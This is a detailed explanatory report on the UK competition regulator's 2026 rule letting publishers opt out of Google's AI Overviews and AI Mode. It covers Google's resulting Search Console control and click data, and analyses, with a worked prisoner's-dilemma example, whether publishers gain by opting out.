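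The CMA also says Google may promote the benefits of its AI features and negotiate with publishers over how they use the controls. Google can therefore offer the Kent newspaper money to stay in AI Overviews without breaching the ban on retaliation.

### Credit, accuracy and trade secrets

The draft required Google to credit publishers' content "sufficiently", and the notes applied this to pages that made a significant contribution to an answer. Google told the CMA that it would be hard to identify those pages and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA agreed that "sufficiently" was ambiguous and that identifying the pages was technically difficult, and it removed the word.

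Google must now take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately, and to give readers a clear way to reach it. Many publishers had wanted the rule to include the word "prominent" or set a minimum standard. The CMA refused because people can reasonably disagree about the best design, and detailed rules might make AI answers worse for readers.

The new wording describes a good credit more clearly but is vaguer about which sources get one. Suppose an AI Overview takes the fine for breaking a hosepipe ban from the Kent newspaper and one minor phrase from a council page. Read literally, the rule covers both sources. But Google can take design and the reader's experience into account, and the rule no longer specifies that the newspaper's larger contribution matters more.

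In January the CMA had also expected Google to publish figures on how accurate its AI answers were. Google objected that these would reveal sensitive information to competitors and help people manipulate its systems, and would not help publishers. The CMA dropped the plan because only Google would have had to publish figures, so nobody could have compared them with other services' accuracy. The CMA had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than other services.

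That is a good argument against publishing a figure, but not against giving one to the CMA in confidence. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026), which lists what Google must report, doesn't require one, though Google must explain publicly how it ensures and measures accuracy. An overall figure would have been of limited use to the Kent newspaper anyway, because it wouldn't have shown how often AI Overviews misreported the newspaper's articles.

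Google worried more broadly that it would have to disclose the inner workings of its AI products. The CMA now lets it leave out commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm Google's legitimate business interests. Google must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. It can't justify an omission just by saying that the information might lead publishers to opt out, or that Google has never published it before. Google could probably keep its formula for choosing sources secret, but it would have a much weaker case for hiding that an AI feature ignores the opt-out.

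The CMA also dropped its request for a list of every product each control covers. Google had said such a list would contradict the request to define the controls without reference to particular products. Google must still describe each control, its purpose and its main exceptions.

### Separate switches, complaints and consent

Several publishers wanted separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are so prominent on the results page that a publisher may feel it has to appear in them, and with a single switch, staying in AI Overviews also means staying in AI Mode.

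The CMA accepted that finer controls inside Search could be effective, but thought they might be more onerous for Google and too complicated for publishers. They could confuse a plumber who opens Search Console twice a year, but that is a weaker reason to deny the choice to a national newspaper with a search team. Google could offer one switch by default and finer settings to those who want them. But if AI Overviews and AI Mode keep merging, as Google says they are, separate switches might soon make little difference.

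Some publishers also asked for more data on how often and why Google crawled their pages, and on which kinds of query led to AI answers. DMG Media asked for reports on "zero-impression grounding", which appears to mean Google using a page for an answer without showing a link to it. The CMA largely kept the list of figures it had proposed in January, so publishers may still not learn when this happens.

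The CMA again decided against a special complaints process for wrongly credited content and pointed out that a publisher could withdraw the affected page. The rule now guarantees that option from March 2027. Before then, a newspaper that wants to withdraw one misreported article may have to withdraw the whole directory or use nosnippet and lose the article's snippet.

Some respondents wanted Google to ask for consent before using any page for AI. They argued that publishers had let Google crawl their sites so that it could show and link to their work in search results, and that AI answers went beyond this. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued in a joint response that an opt-out would be ineffective, and proposed compulsory licensing. They said an EU copyright directive had already given publishers the right to refuse or charge for use of their work, but Google's stronger bargaining position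 had undermined that right.

The CMA replied that its rule was independent of copyright policy, which the government was reviewing separately, so it didn't decide what the law allows Google to copy. Its reply doesn't address the objection that many site owners will never find the setting.

Google argued the opposite in the government's review, warning that parts of the rule could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The International Center for Law and Economics, a research organisation, similarly told the CMA that Google would need publishers' effective consent for grounding while other AI developers only had to obey copyright law.

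The CMA answered that the rule dealt with problems caused by Google's position in search, and promised to watch for inconsistent results. This answer is mostly convincing, because the Kent newspaper can block another AI company's crawler without losing its place in Google's results, but it can't do the same with Googlebot. Google's complaint would be stronger if its rivals gained an advantage by ignoring publishers' wishes.

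The CMA also refused to stop Google from using open datasets that contain opted-out pages. Many publishers said the legality of some of these datasets was disputed or unclear. Another respondent, Derick Rethans, pointed out that open datasets often don't record where their contents came from, so Google might not be able to credit the original source.

The CMA replied that the rule was about pages Google crawls itself, and that anybody can use open datasets. Google gains no special advantage from material its rivals can also use. But this doesn't give the newspaper control over its articles, which was also an aim of the rule. The gap probably matters more for training than for grounding, because a dataset collected months ago is little use for answering questions about today's news. In another small concession, the notes now say Google should not "knowingly" pay someone else to crawl a site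 that has opted out. The word "knowingly" wasn't in the January version.

### Separate crawlers

Many publishers thought that Google should use separate crawlers for search and AI instead of offering more settings. In the version that the CMA described in January, Google would have three:

1. One crawler would collect pages for the ordinary search index.
2. Another would collect pages for training and fine-tuning.
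3. A third would collect pages for grounding or summarising.

The Kent newspaper would name all three crawlers in its robots.txt file, allowing the search crawler and blocking the other two. Google would keep the pages from each crawler separate, and AI Overviews would draw only on what the grounding crawler had collected. Google would also need to be under a duty not to combine the collections. Otherwise, it could use the search crawler's copy of the newspaper's articles in its AI answers.

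Cloudflare told the CMA that this would not be technically difficult, because Google already ran several crawlers. It expected sites that blocked some of them to handle less traffic, and sites that allowed them all to see no significant increase. The Association of Online Publishers, a trade body, noted that Microsoft and OpenAI already operated separate crawlers. The News/Media Alliance asked for separate scrapers "or functional equivalent", one for each use. The CMA recorded its view that separation was the most proportionate solution.

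Publishers valued separate crawlers partly for the evidence they would provide. A website's server logs record which crawler fetched a page and when, but with a single Googlebot they don't record the purpose of the visit. With separate crawlers, the newspaper could see how often Google requested its articles for grounding and use this in negotiations. It could also manage access through other companies' tools or sell access through an online marketplace.

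Google called separation an extreme structural remedy that would disrupt Search and its users. The estimates below are yearly averages over five years, except the electricity figure, which covers one year. The last row is the CMA's January estimate for the rule it chose instead.

| Cost | Source of estimate | Amount per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate crawlers: direct cost to Google | Google | Over £150 million |
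| Separate crawlers: cost to websites, hosts and delivery networks | Google | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| Separate crawlers: data transfer costs for websites | CMA | At least £25 million to £50 million |
| Separate crawlers: Google's extra electricity | CMA | £30 million to £45 million |
| Publisher CR: direct cost to Google | CMA | Up to £40 million |

Google's direct costs included running the extra crawler, building a second index, moving data into it and controlling which products could read it. The company expected to spend more on retraining its models and to lose billions of pounds a year by taking staff off other AI work. Its estimate for other companies included a "chilling effect on innovation", which is hard to measure. Google warned that its estimates were "directional only".

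The CMA therefore made its own rough calculations. To estimate websites' data transfer costs, it started with the size of Google's index, 100 million gigabytes. OpenAI's crawlers were about 30% as active as Googlebot in July 2025, so the CMA assumed that an extra Google crawler would fetch 30% of the index each month, or 30 million gigabytes. At Google Cloud's price of $0.12 per gigabyte, a year's total of 360 million gigabytes would cost websites about $43 million. The CMA converted this to pounds, assumed no cost in the first year, and discounted and averaged the rest over five years, which gave about £25 million. Doubling the amount of data gave £50 million.

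These costs would be tiny for most sites. £50 million spread over the 20 billion or more websites in Google's index is at most a quarter of a penny each. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said that separate crawlers would not materially increase the load on their servers, and the calculation suggests they are right. The CMA replied, also correctly, that small costs add up over so many sites, but it was counting costs to websites worldwide, while its estimate of the Publisher CR's benefits covered only the UK.

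The electricity figure is less reliable, and the CMA itself called the method "highly illustrative". The CMA started with the electricity used by Common Crawl, an organisation that gathers and publishes large collections of web pages, which is about 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. It then multiplied this by 15,000, to 150 million kilowatt-hours, because Googlebot makes far more requests and also fetches images and code.

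Separate crawlers would cost Google more than the CMA's upper limit for the whole Publisher CR even if Google's estimate of its direct costs were more than three times too high. Google would also plausibly spend more on fetching and storing billions of pages twice than on marking pages it already has. Cloudflare was right that Google runs several crawlers, but the CMA pointed out that the others are much smaller than Googlebot. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and its other crawlers 4.3%.

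Microsoft and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also told the CMA that requiring separate crawlers would be disproportionate. Microsoft's opposition is more notable than Google's because Microsoft owns Bing and could have gained from a rule that burdened its main competitor in search. But Microsoft may also have worried that a regulator would later impose the same rule on Bing.

Cost was decisive only because the CMA considered separate crawlers and better controls comparably effective, so it had to choose the less onerous option. If it had found separate crawlers clearly more effective, it would have had to decide whether the extra benefit justified the extra cost.

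The CMA treated them as comparable mainly because somebody would have to monitor Google's internal systems either way. A server log shows that Google's search crawler fetched an article, but not whether Google later passed it to an AI model. The CMA also thought publishers could make an informed choice without the extra data from separate crawlers.

The point about monitoring is correct, but separation might still protect publishers better against mistakes. If Google keeps one index and an engineer forgets to make a new AI feature check the opt-out, the feature can use the newspaper's articles. The same mistake would not expose them if the feature could read only a separate AI index that left them out. The CMA's choice is defensible on cost, but it makes publishers depend more on Google's checks working in every AI feature.

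### All publishers, but only readers in the UK

The rule covers publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI output that Google shows to people in the UK. A recipe site in Ohio can keep its pages out of an AI Overview shown in Maidstone, but the Kent newspaper has no right under the rule to keep its articles out of one shown in Ohio. The CMA considers it reasonable for Google to rely on the location that a person's device reports.

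The CMA based the final scope on the reader's location because publishers in different countries compete for the same readers. If only British sites could opt out, a Kent newspaper might lose readers to AI answers built from foreign sites that could not.

This scope gives most British publishers most of what they need, since the CMA found that the clear majority of their revenue appears to come from UK users. It is less useful to publishers with many readers abroad. *The Guardian* earns 38% of its revenue overseas, and *The Independent* earns about a quarter in the United States.

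### Deadlines and checks

The CMA's press release said that Google had nine months to make all the changes. Most of the duties have an earlier deadline.

| Date | What is due |
| --- | --- |
| 3 July 2026 | Google's plan for complying, and the name of the officer responsible |
| 3 December 2026 | All duties except page-level control |
| 3 January 2027 | First compliance report |
| 3 March 2027 | Page-level control over grounding in Search |
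| 3 July 2027 | Second compliance report |
| 3 July 2028 | First annual report |

From 3 December 2026, the Kent newspaper has the right to withdraw its investigations from AI answers if they are all in one directory, but it may have to wait until March if they are scattered across the site. Some publishers thought even six months was too long, arguing that Google could build the controls on its existing systems. The rule lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it earlier.

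The CMA has also dropped the independent audit it initially wanted. Google had called the audit inefficient and disproportionate, and argued that its own internal processes were enough to show compliance. The CMA now relies on Google's plan and reports, and on its own power to demand information or bring in an outside expert if it has concerns. A Google officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that each report is complete and accurate. This is a loss for publishers who doubted that Google would run the controls as described, because an audit would have tested the controls before anyone suspected a problem.

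The reports must cover how each control works, how many publishers use it and what Google has done to make sure opted-out pages stay out. In January the CMA also wanted details of any case where a publisher's decision about the controls was subject to a contract with Google. The June list of required contents doesn't include this, though the CMA plans to monitor deals between Google and publishers in other ways. In July Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, told a House of Lords committee that the CMA was ready to consider payment for content if the rule wasn't enough.

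Publishers may not see the reports as soon as the CMA does. In January the CMA wanted Google to publish a version of each report on the day it submitted the confidential one. Under the final arrangements, Google submits the report first, and the CMA then tells it what to publish. The first report covers the period up to 3 December, which includes only one day on which the duties were in force. The second report will be the first to cover the page-level control.

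## The control Google released between June and December 2026

On 3 June 2026, the day the CMA imposed its rule, Google began testing the Search generative AI control, which lets some UK sites opt out of its AI answers. A site that opts out should keep its links, ranking and snippets in ordinary results. No earlier setting let sites opt out of AI answers and keep all three.

### Including, excluding and inheriting

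The control is in Search Console's settings, under "Search generative AI". Sites are included in Google's AI features by default, but an owner can exclude a site's links and content. If the Kent newspaper opts out, Google stops using its pages to ground AI answers and stops linking to them there, according to Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*. The newspaper then gets no impressions or clicks from those features.

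The control covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. Google expects to update this list as it develops Search. In January the CMA asked for a definition based on what a service does. With a list, publishers have to wait for Google to add each new feature.

Google's wording in Search Console favours staying in the AI features. PPC Land reported that Google describes inclusion as a way to maximise a site's visibility and warns that an excluded site will get no traffic from these features. Both statements are accurate, but Google doesn't mention that some readers may click an ordinary link instead. The CMA allows Google to promote its AI features, so the wording probably doesn't break the rule.

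Google applies the setting to a "property", its term for a site or part of a site that someone has registered in Search Console. A domain property covers every address on a domain, including subdomains such as a blog. A URL-prefix property covers only addresses that begin with a specified URL, so an owner can register a single folder.

A property without its own setting follows the closest property above it that has one. Suppose the Kent newspaper registers its whole domain, its investigations folder and a folder of short summaries inside the investigations folder. It leaves the domain included, excludes the investigations and includes the summaries. Google can then use the news stories and the summaries in AI answers, but not the investigations. If the editor later excludes the domain, the news stories drop out but the summaries stay in, because they have their own setting. A publisher that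 wants to opt out completely therefore has to check its folders as well.

The control can block folders as well as whole domains, and Google's own examples include folders several levels deep. PPC Land was wrong to report that it can't block folders. It also reported that the control can't block single pages. An owner might be able to exclude one article by registering its full address as a property, but Google doesn't present the control as a way to do this, and it would be impractical for 500 investigations scattered across a site.

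A folder's setting also depends on the exact form of its address. Google treats addresses with and without "www" as separate, as it does secure and insecure addresses. Most sites send visitors to one version, so this will rarely matter, but a setting for the whole domain avoids the problem.

Most content drops out within one or two days of a change. Google warns that some may take longer because of "caching and propagation across Google systems". This fits the expectation that Google would have to clear saved answers as well as filter new ones. Unlike nosnippet, the control doesn't depend on Googlebot's next visit, because Google already has the owner's choice in Search Console. The first version therefore avoids the repeated crawling that Google had cited when objecting to page-level control.

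### How the control fits with the older settings

Google describes no limit by country, so exclusion appears to apply to readers everywhere. The control therefore lets the Kent newspaper keep its articles out of an AI Overview shown in Ohio, which the CMA's rule doesn't. But the newspaper can't use the control to withdraw from AI answers in Britain, where it sells most of its subscriptions, while staying in them abroad.

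Some material can still reach AI answers by other routes. Google warns owners that content from other sites "may appear similar to yours", for example when a rival summarises an investigation. The control also doesn't override an owner's choice to take part in services such as Google Ads or Merchant Center, so a shop that excludes its website hasn't withdrawn the product data it uploads to Merchant Center. Google doesn't mention its AI deals with newspapers, but the words "such as" mean that its list of services could include them.

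The new control doesn't replace page tags such as nosnippet, which remain useful for withholding a single page or passage. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* that Google added the control to its general guide for site owners on 21 October, alongside the tags. A site that used nosnippet only to avoid AI Overviews can now exclude itself through Search Console, remove the tag, and get its snippets back once Googlebot revisits the pages.

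The control does not affect training, which publishers still refuse through Google-Extended. A site's ordinary links and snippets stay the same under any combination of the two settings.

| Search generative AI control | Google-Extended | Source for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Future training of Search's AI models | Gemini training and grounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Include | Allow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
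| Include | Block | Yes | No | No |
| Exclude | Allow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exclude | Block | No | No | No |

In October, Google announced a shared signal for training preferences that will let a site refuse training by all participating AI companies with one instruction in robots.txt. Google plans to support it in 2027, and Microsoft's Bing has announced similar plans. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, Google will treat that instruction as if the site had blocked Google-Extended, unless the site mentions Google-Extended separately.

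A newspaper that refuses training in this way will therefore disappear from Gemini's sources too. It can avoid this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but then Google may train on its articles. The signal suits publishers that want to refuse both uses, but it doesn't offer the separate choice many publishers had asked the CMA for.

### From the first test to worldwide release

Google released the control in stages.

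| Date | Event | Days from Connal's remark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 January 2026 | Google announces that it is exploring an opt-out | 14 before |
| 11 February 2026 | Connal speaks in London | 0 |
| 18 March 2026 | Google announces that it is developing further updates | 35 after |
| 3 June 2026 | Google begins testing with some UK sites | 112 after |
| 9 July 2026 | A news site reports sightings outside the UK | 148 after |
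| 31 August 2026 | Google completes the worldwide release | 201 after |
| 3 March 2027 | Deadline for page-level control | 385 after |

The wider release began without a formal announcement. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026) collected reports from consultants who had found the control on some American clients' sites but not others. It had also appeared overnight on Search Engine Roundtable's own site.

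At the end of August, Google added a note to its help page saying that all websites worldwide now had the control, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026) noted that Google's help pages still described the release of the accompanying performance reports as incomplete, and that a site with too few AI impressions might not see a report.

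The 112 days between the remark and the first test don't measure how long the project took. Google was already exploring an opt-out when Connal spoke, and had privately indicated to the CMA when one might go live. Nobody outside Google knows when its engineers started. Google began the test on 3 June, the day of the CMA's decision, and could have timed it to match, so the engineers may have finished earlier.

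The dates also don't show how many people did the work. A team of five engineers or 50 could have released the control on the same day, but over 112 days the five would have put in about a year and a half of one person's time, and the 50 about 15 years.

Publishers didn't have to wait years for a usable opt-out, as they might have feared from the phrase "huge engineering project". Google finished the worldwide release 94 days before the CMA's deadline, although the rule covered only AI output shown in the UK. It took 89 days to go from the first test to full release. Large companies often release changes gradually, so this isn't a sign of unusual difficulty, but testing accounts for a good part of the time.

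However, the first release left out page-level control, which Google had told the CMA would take additional engineering. If Connal's "more granular controls" included control over single pages, Google still hadn't finished the project almost ten months after she described it. If she meant only a way to separate AI answers from ordinary results, Google had a working version in under four months.

### Impressions in June, clicks in December

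Site owners deciding whether to opt out need to know what they get from the AI features. Google released two performance reports alongside the control, one for AI answers in Search and one for AI features in Discover. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), both showed impressions by page, country and date. The Search report also showed them by device.

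The reports didn't include clicks. The Kent newspaper could learn that its hosepipe article had appeared in 5,000 AI answers, but not whether anyone had visited its site. Google promised in June to introduce more metrics over time. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google had nothing to announce on 2 November. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that some publishers wanted the click data before they tested the opt-out.

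Google began adding clicks and click-through rates on 1 December, two days before the CMA's deadline. It announced the change, which applies to sites worldwide, in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026). Google had expected the engagement data to be a small part of the cost, yet it added clicks six months after impressions, so its release dates are a poor guide to how hard something was to build.

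An impression now means that Google showed a user a link to the site in an AI feature, according to the definitions quoted in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). If Google uses an article to write an answer but doesn't link to it, the report doesn't count that use. DMG Media had asked the CMA for data on this kind of use, and publishers still don't have it. The Search report also combines data for AI Overviews and AI Mode, as the CMA allows.

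Google also announced "query groups", which sort people's searches into topics. Google won't show individual queries, because many are unique and could compromise users' privacy. This concern is reasonable, since people put personal details into long questions. But if the newspaper learns only that its article appeared for searches about water restrictions, it can't tell which question led to a wrong answer about fines. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) described query groups, and a figure called AI impression share, as still to come.

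Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, examined the new click data for several sites on the day it came out. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) noted a possible problem with the click-through rates. Google doesn't explain whether the AI report counts links in the Top Stories box, a row of news headlines that can appear in an AI Overview as well as in ordinary results.

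Counting both kinds of link together could change the reported click rate a lot. Suppose the hosepipe article appears 1,000 times in a Top Stories box inside an AI Overview and gets 60 clicks there, and appears 4,000 times as a cited source and gets 40 clicks. If Google counts both, the report shows 100 clicks from 5,000 impressions, a rate of 2%. The rate for citations alone is 1%, so an editor who wants to know how often readers follow citations would see double the true rate.

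The AI figures also aren't available yet through Search Console's API, Wilson-Beales noted, so publishers have to read them on the site or export them by hand. This is more of a nuisance for a company with dozens of titles than for the Kent newspaper.

When Google launched the control, it said that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features in Search get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales found that most of the sites he checked didn't get a higher rate, though he acknowledged that they weren't a fair sample. Click-through rates also don't measure how many people would have visited a site if Google hadn't shown them an AI answer.

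### What Google had delivered when the duties took force

The table compares Google's main duties with what Google had released by early December. Most of these duties appear in the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Control over grounding in Search, for sites and directories | Available worldwide since 31 August |
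| Control over grounding in Search, for single pages | Not released; due by 3 March 2027 |
| Control over training of Search's AI models | Offered through Google-Extended |
| Control over training and grounding outside Search | Offered through Google-Extended |
| No penalty for opting out | Google states that the control is not a ranking signal elsewhere in Search |
| Explanation of how Google uses publishers' content | Help pages, which Google expanded in October and November |
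| Engagement figures | Impressions since June; clicks and click-through rates since 1 December |
| Clear and accurate attribution | More links within answers, and website previews |
| Explanation of Google's approach to attribution | Unclear |

Google had released something for nearly every duty that came into force on 3 December, but it is harder to judge whether each item is good enough. The CMA hasn't set a maximum time for an opt-out to take effect. One or two days seems quick enough for a publisher that objects to AI answers in general, but slow for one that wants to stop a damaging error.

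Attribution is the least certain item. The links and previews that Google described in June relate to its duty to give readers a clear way to reach its sources. But the CMA also requires Google to publish an explanation of how it decides whom to credit, and new links do not provide one.

Publishers can check some of this themselves. If the Kent newspaper excludes its investigations folder, the folder's AI impressions in Search Console should fall to zero within a few days. The editor can also search for the investigations and look for links to them in the AI answers. Neither check would detect an answer that used an investigation without linking to it, and the first relies on Google's own count. The newspaper has no comparable way to check whether Google has trained a model on its articles.

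The ban on penalties may be tested first over Top Stories. Wilson-Beales mentioned reports that a site that opts out could lose its place in the Top Stories box when Google shows the box inside an AI Overview. Google hasn't confirmed this. If the reports are right, Google could argue that the box is part of an AI feature the site chose to leave. The site could reply that Top Stories belongs to ordinary search and that Google has only moved it. The answer matters because sites give up more by opting out as Google puts more ordinary links inside its AI Overviews.

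The CMA had expected Google to start making changes well before the 3 December deadline, and Google did. By 5 December there was no sign of a page-level control, or of a public statement from the CMA on whether Google had complied. Google's first compliance report isn't due until 3 January 2027, so the lack of a verdict is not evidence that the CMA was satisfied.

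## Whether opting out helps a publisher

A publisher that opts out gives up its links in Google's AI answers, but Google keeps showing those answers to the publisher's readers. There is now good evidence that AI Overviews reduce visits to websites, but much less that a site regains those visits by opting out, and hardly any site seems to have tried so far.

### How many visits AI Overviews cost

The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, of what Americans clicked on after a Google search. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), apparently a fuller analysis of the same data, covers a month of browsing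 by a representative panel of 900 people. Panel members also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an AI Overview.

Google doesn't show AI Overviews at random, which complicates the comparison. Somebody who types "hosepipe ban fine" wants one number and might not have clicked on a result even without an AI Overview, while somebody who types the name of the Kent newspaper wants its website and will click. The gap remained after the fuller analysis adjusted for differences between panellists and for features of a query that make an AI Overview more likely, but the analysis couldn't adjust for differences that weren't measured.

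Randomised experiments avoid this problem. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, cites two from 2026, one by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen and one by Stephanie Wang and colleagues. Both found that AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appear. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that one experiment found 38% fewer clicks on ordinary results and 33% more searches ending without a click.

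Search Engine Journal reported that clicks *rose* by 38% when the researchers removed the AI Overviews, which is different from a 38% fall when AI Overviews are shown. If a page gets 100 clicks without an AI Overview and 62 with one, removing the AI Overview raises its clicks by 61%. Liu's summary supports the 38% fall. Google's own randomised experiment also found a fall, but the CMA withheld its size.

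Several companies have published figures that cover more of the web but are weaker evidence of the cause. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, analysed 300,000 keywords and found that top-ranking pages had a 58% lower click-through rate when an AI Overview appeared. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, reported that the share of news searches without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Chartbeat, whose software measures publishers' audiences, found that Google Search sent publishers a third less traffic worldwide over the course of 2025.

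Similarweb and Chartbeat compared one period with another, so their figures also include the effects of other changes, such as some people now asking ChatGPT instead of Google. Liu cites research by Qiaoni Shi and colleagues, who found that people went on to a website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. If a reader in Maidstone asks ChatGPT about the hosepipe ban, the Kent newspaper may lose a visit that it can't recover by changing a Google setting.

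### Google's reply

At another event in London the day after Connal's talk, her colleague Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, disputed the charts of falling traffic. According to Tobitt, he said Google's internal data showed no fall in total referrals from Search, but that these now went to "more disparate" sources. He argued that charts such as Chartbeat's covered a limited number of publishers or a single market, and that some of the traffic had moved to "emerging news sources".

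Venkataraman's claim can be true even if the experiments are right, because people may be searching more. If AI Overviews appear on 40% of searches and cut clicks on those searches by 40%, clicks per search fall by 16%, assuming all searches would otherwise produce the same number of clicks. A 19% rise in searches would then keep total clicks level. Venkataraman gave no figures in the remarks Tobitt reported, so nobody outside Google can check his claim.

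His explanation fits some of the evidence. Liu cites a study that found AI Overviews had increased activity in the Reddit communities they can link to. But Chartbeat's data doesn't show traffic moving from large publishers to small ones. Over two years, search referrals fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. New sites that don't use Chartbeat could still have gained. Even if total traffic has held steady, the Kent newspaper is worse off if its share has gone to other sites.

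Google has also argued that AI Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", visits in which the reader goes straight back to the results. Search Engine Journal pointed out that people should then have been less satisfied when the experimenters removed the AI Overviews, because they would have had to make those pointless visits again, but satisfaction didn't change. This counts against Google's argument, though asking people how satisfied they are is an imprecise way to measure the value of a visit. A short visit can also be worth something to a newspaper, which may show an advertisement to a reader who only wants to know the size of a fine.

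### Leaving alone and leaving together

These studies all compare searches or periods with AI Overviews to those without them. But when a newspaper opts out, its readers still see an AI Overview, now built from other sites' pages, and the newspaper keeps only its ordinary link below it.

Suppose ten equally good publishers compete for 1,000 searches, and Pew's percentages apply exactly. With an AI Overview on every results page, people click 80 times on ordinary links and 10 times on links inside the AI Overview. If no publisher opts out, each gets 9 clicks, 8 from ordinary links and 1 from the AI Overview. If only one opts out, it gets 8, and the other nine share the click it loses. If all ten opt out and Google has nothing left to build an AI Overview from, people click 150 times on ordinary links, which gives each publisher 15 clicks.

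| Publishers that opt out | Clicks for each one that stays | Clicks for each one that leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | – |
| One | 9.1 | 8 |
| Nine | 18 | 8 |
| All ten | – | 15 |

The ten publishers would get 15 clicks each if they all opted out, and 9 each if they all stayed. But if nine opt out, the tenth gets 18 clicks by staying, because every click inside the AI Overview goes to it, and only 15 by opting out too. Staying is therefore each publisher's best choice whatever the others do, so all ten stay. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Ponsford used in the title of his article about Google's AI deals.

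The result depends on the number of publishers. With *n* publishers, the only one that hasn't opted out gets 80/*n* + 10 clicks, and if it leaves too, each gets 150/*n*. Staying is therefore better only if *n* is more than 7. With five publishers, the last one gets 26 clicks by staying and 30 by leaving, and once all five have left, none has a reason to return. But a publisher that leaves alone drops from 18 clicks to 16. Each publisher in a small group therefore needs an assurance that the others will leave, while each one in a large group has an incentive to break an agreement to leave.

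Pew's percentages probably overstate what publishers would gain by opting out together, because some searches with AI Overviews would have produced few clicks anyway. If an AI Overview cuts ordinary clicks by 38%, as in the experiment, people make 93 ordinary clicks with it, instead of the 80 based on Pew's percentages. A publisher then gets 10.3 clicks if all ten stay and 9.3 if it is the only one to opt out, so the dilemma remains.

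A more doubtful assumption is that the AI Overview disappears when all ten publishers leave. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* argues that Google would have plenty of other material, including Reddit, Wikipedia and pages that rephrase publishers' work. If Google can answer from the water company's website, each publisher gets 8 clicks, fewer than if they had all stayed. Leaving together works only if nearly every adequate source leaves, or if the answers become so poor that Google stops showing them.

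Search Engine Land similarly argues that if the travel agency Expedia opted out, people would still plan holidays and Google would show them another company. But Expedia can benefit from a mention in an AI answer even if the reader doesn't click, because they may book with it later. The Kent newspaper earns most of its money when people read its articles, so a mention without a visit is worth less to it.

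### When leaving alone might pay

A publisher with no substitutes can gain clicks by opting out. If the Kent newspaper is the only source for an answer, it gets 90 clicks from 1,000 searches by staying and 150 by leaving, provided Google then shows no AI Overview. If Google instead writes a poor answer from other pages, the newspaper gets fewer than 150 clicks and readers may be misinformed. An exclusive investigation may be the only source for a few hours, until rivals publish their own versions. Reports of local court cases that nobody else covers may remain the only source for longer.

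New subscriptions could also offset the advertising income a publisher loses by opting out. Suppose 1,000 visits a month earn the newspaper £20 in advertising, and it would lose all of them by opting out. Four extra subscribers paying £5 a month would replace that income. A newspaper might gain those subscribers if AI Overviews had been giving away the part of its articles that people would pay for. But it won't gain them if Google can get the same facts elsewhere, so a paywall is a good reason to opt out mainly for a publisher whose articles are hard to replace.

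Most searches still don't produce an AI Overview, which makes all the differences smaller. Similarweb estimated that 43% of US searches produced one in July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. If AI Overviews appear on 400 of the 1,000 searches, each of the ten publishers gets 12.6 clicks when all stay, and a publisher that is the only one to leave gets 12.2. That is a loss of 3%, compared with 11% when every search has an AI Overview. The gain when all ten leave together also shrinks, from 67% to 19%.

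The newspaper could exclude its investigations folder but keep its weather and travel pages in the AI answers. Those pages may attract a few clicks there and would be easy to replace. This is probably the most sensible way for many publishers to start, and it should become more practical when Google introduces page-level control.

The switch for opting out of AI Overviews also covers AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. Abu-Fadel reported that David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers working on AI standards, told Digiday that publishers may hesitate because the switch affects so many features at once. In July, Southern (2026) warned in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that opting out might also lose a site its place in Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews, which could mean losing far more than the 1 click in 9 in the example.

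### One site's month outside the AI answers

Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on how to appear in search results, opted its own site out of Google's AI features from 1 to 29 September 2026. Within an hour, its impressions in those features had fallen by more than 99%, according to Liu's account of the firm's report. Its links disappeared from AI Overviews even for searches where it still ranked first, and they returned when it opted back in. Liu checked this against independent records of Google's results. Shortly before the trial, Google had cited Zyppy in 6 of 10 AI Overviews for searches where the site ranked in the top ten. During the trial, it cited Zyppy in none of 7.

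The control therefore worked, at least for one small site, but it is less clear whether opting out helped the site. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) almost certainly describes the same trial. It also reports a possible rise in clicks on the site's ordinary listings while it was opted out.

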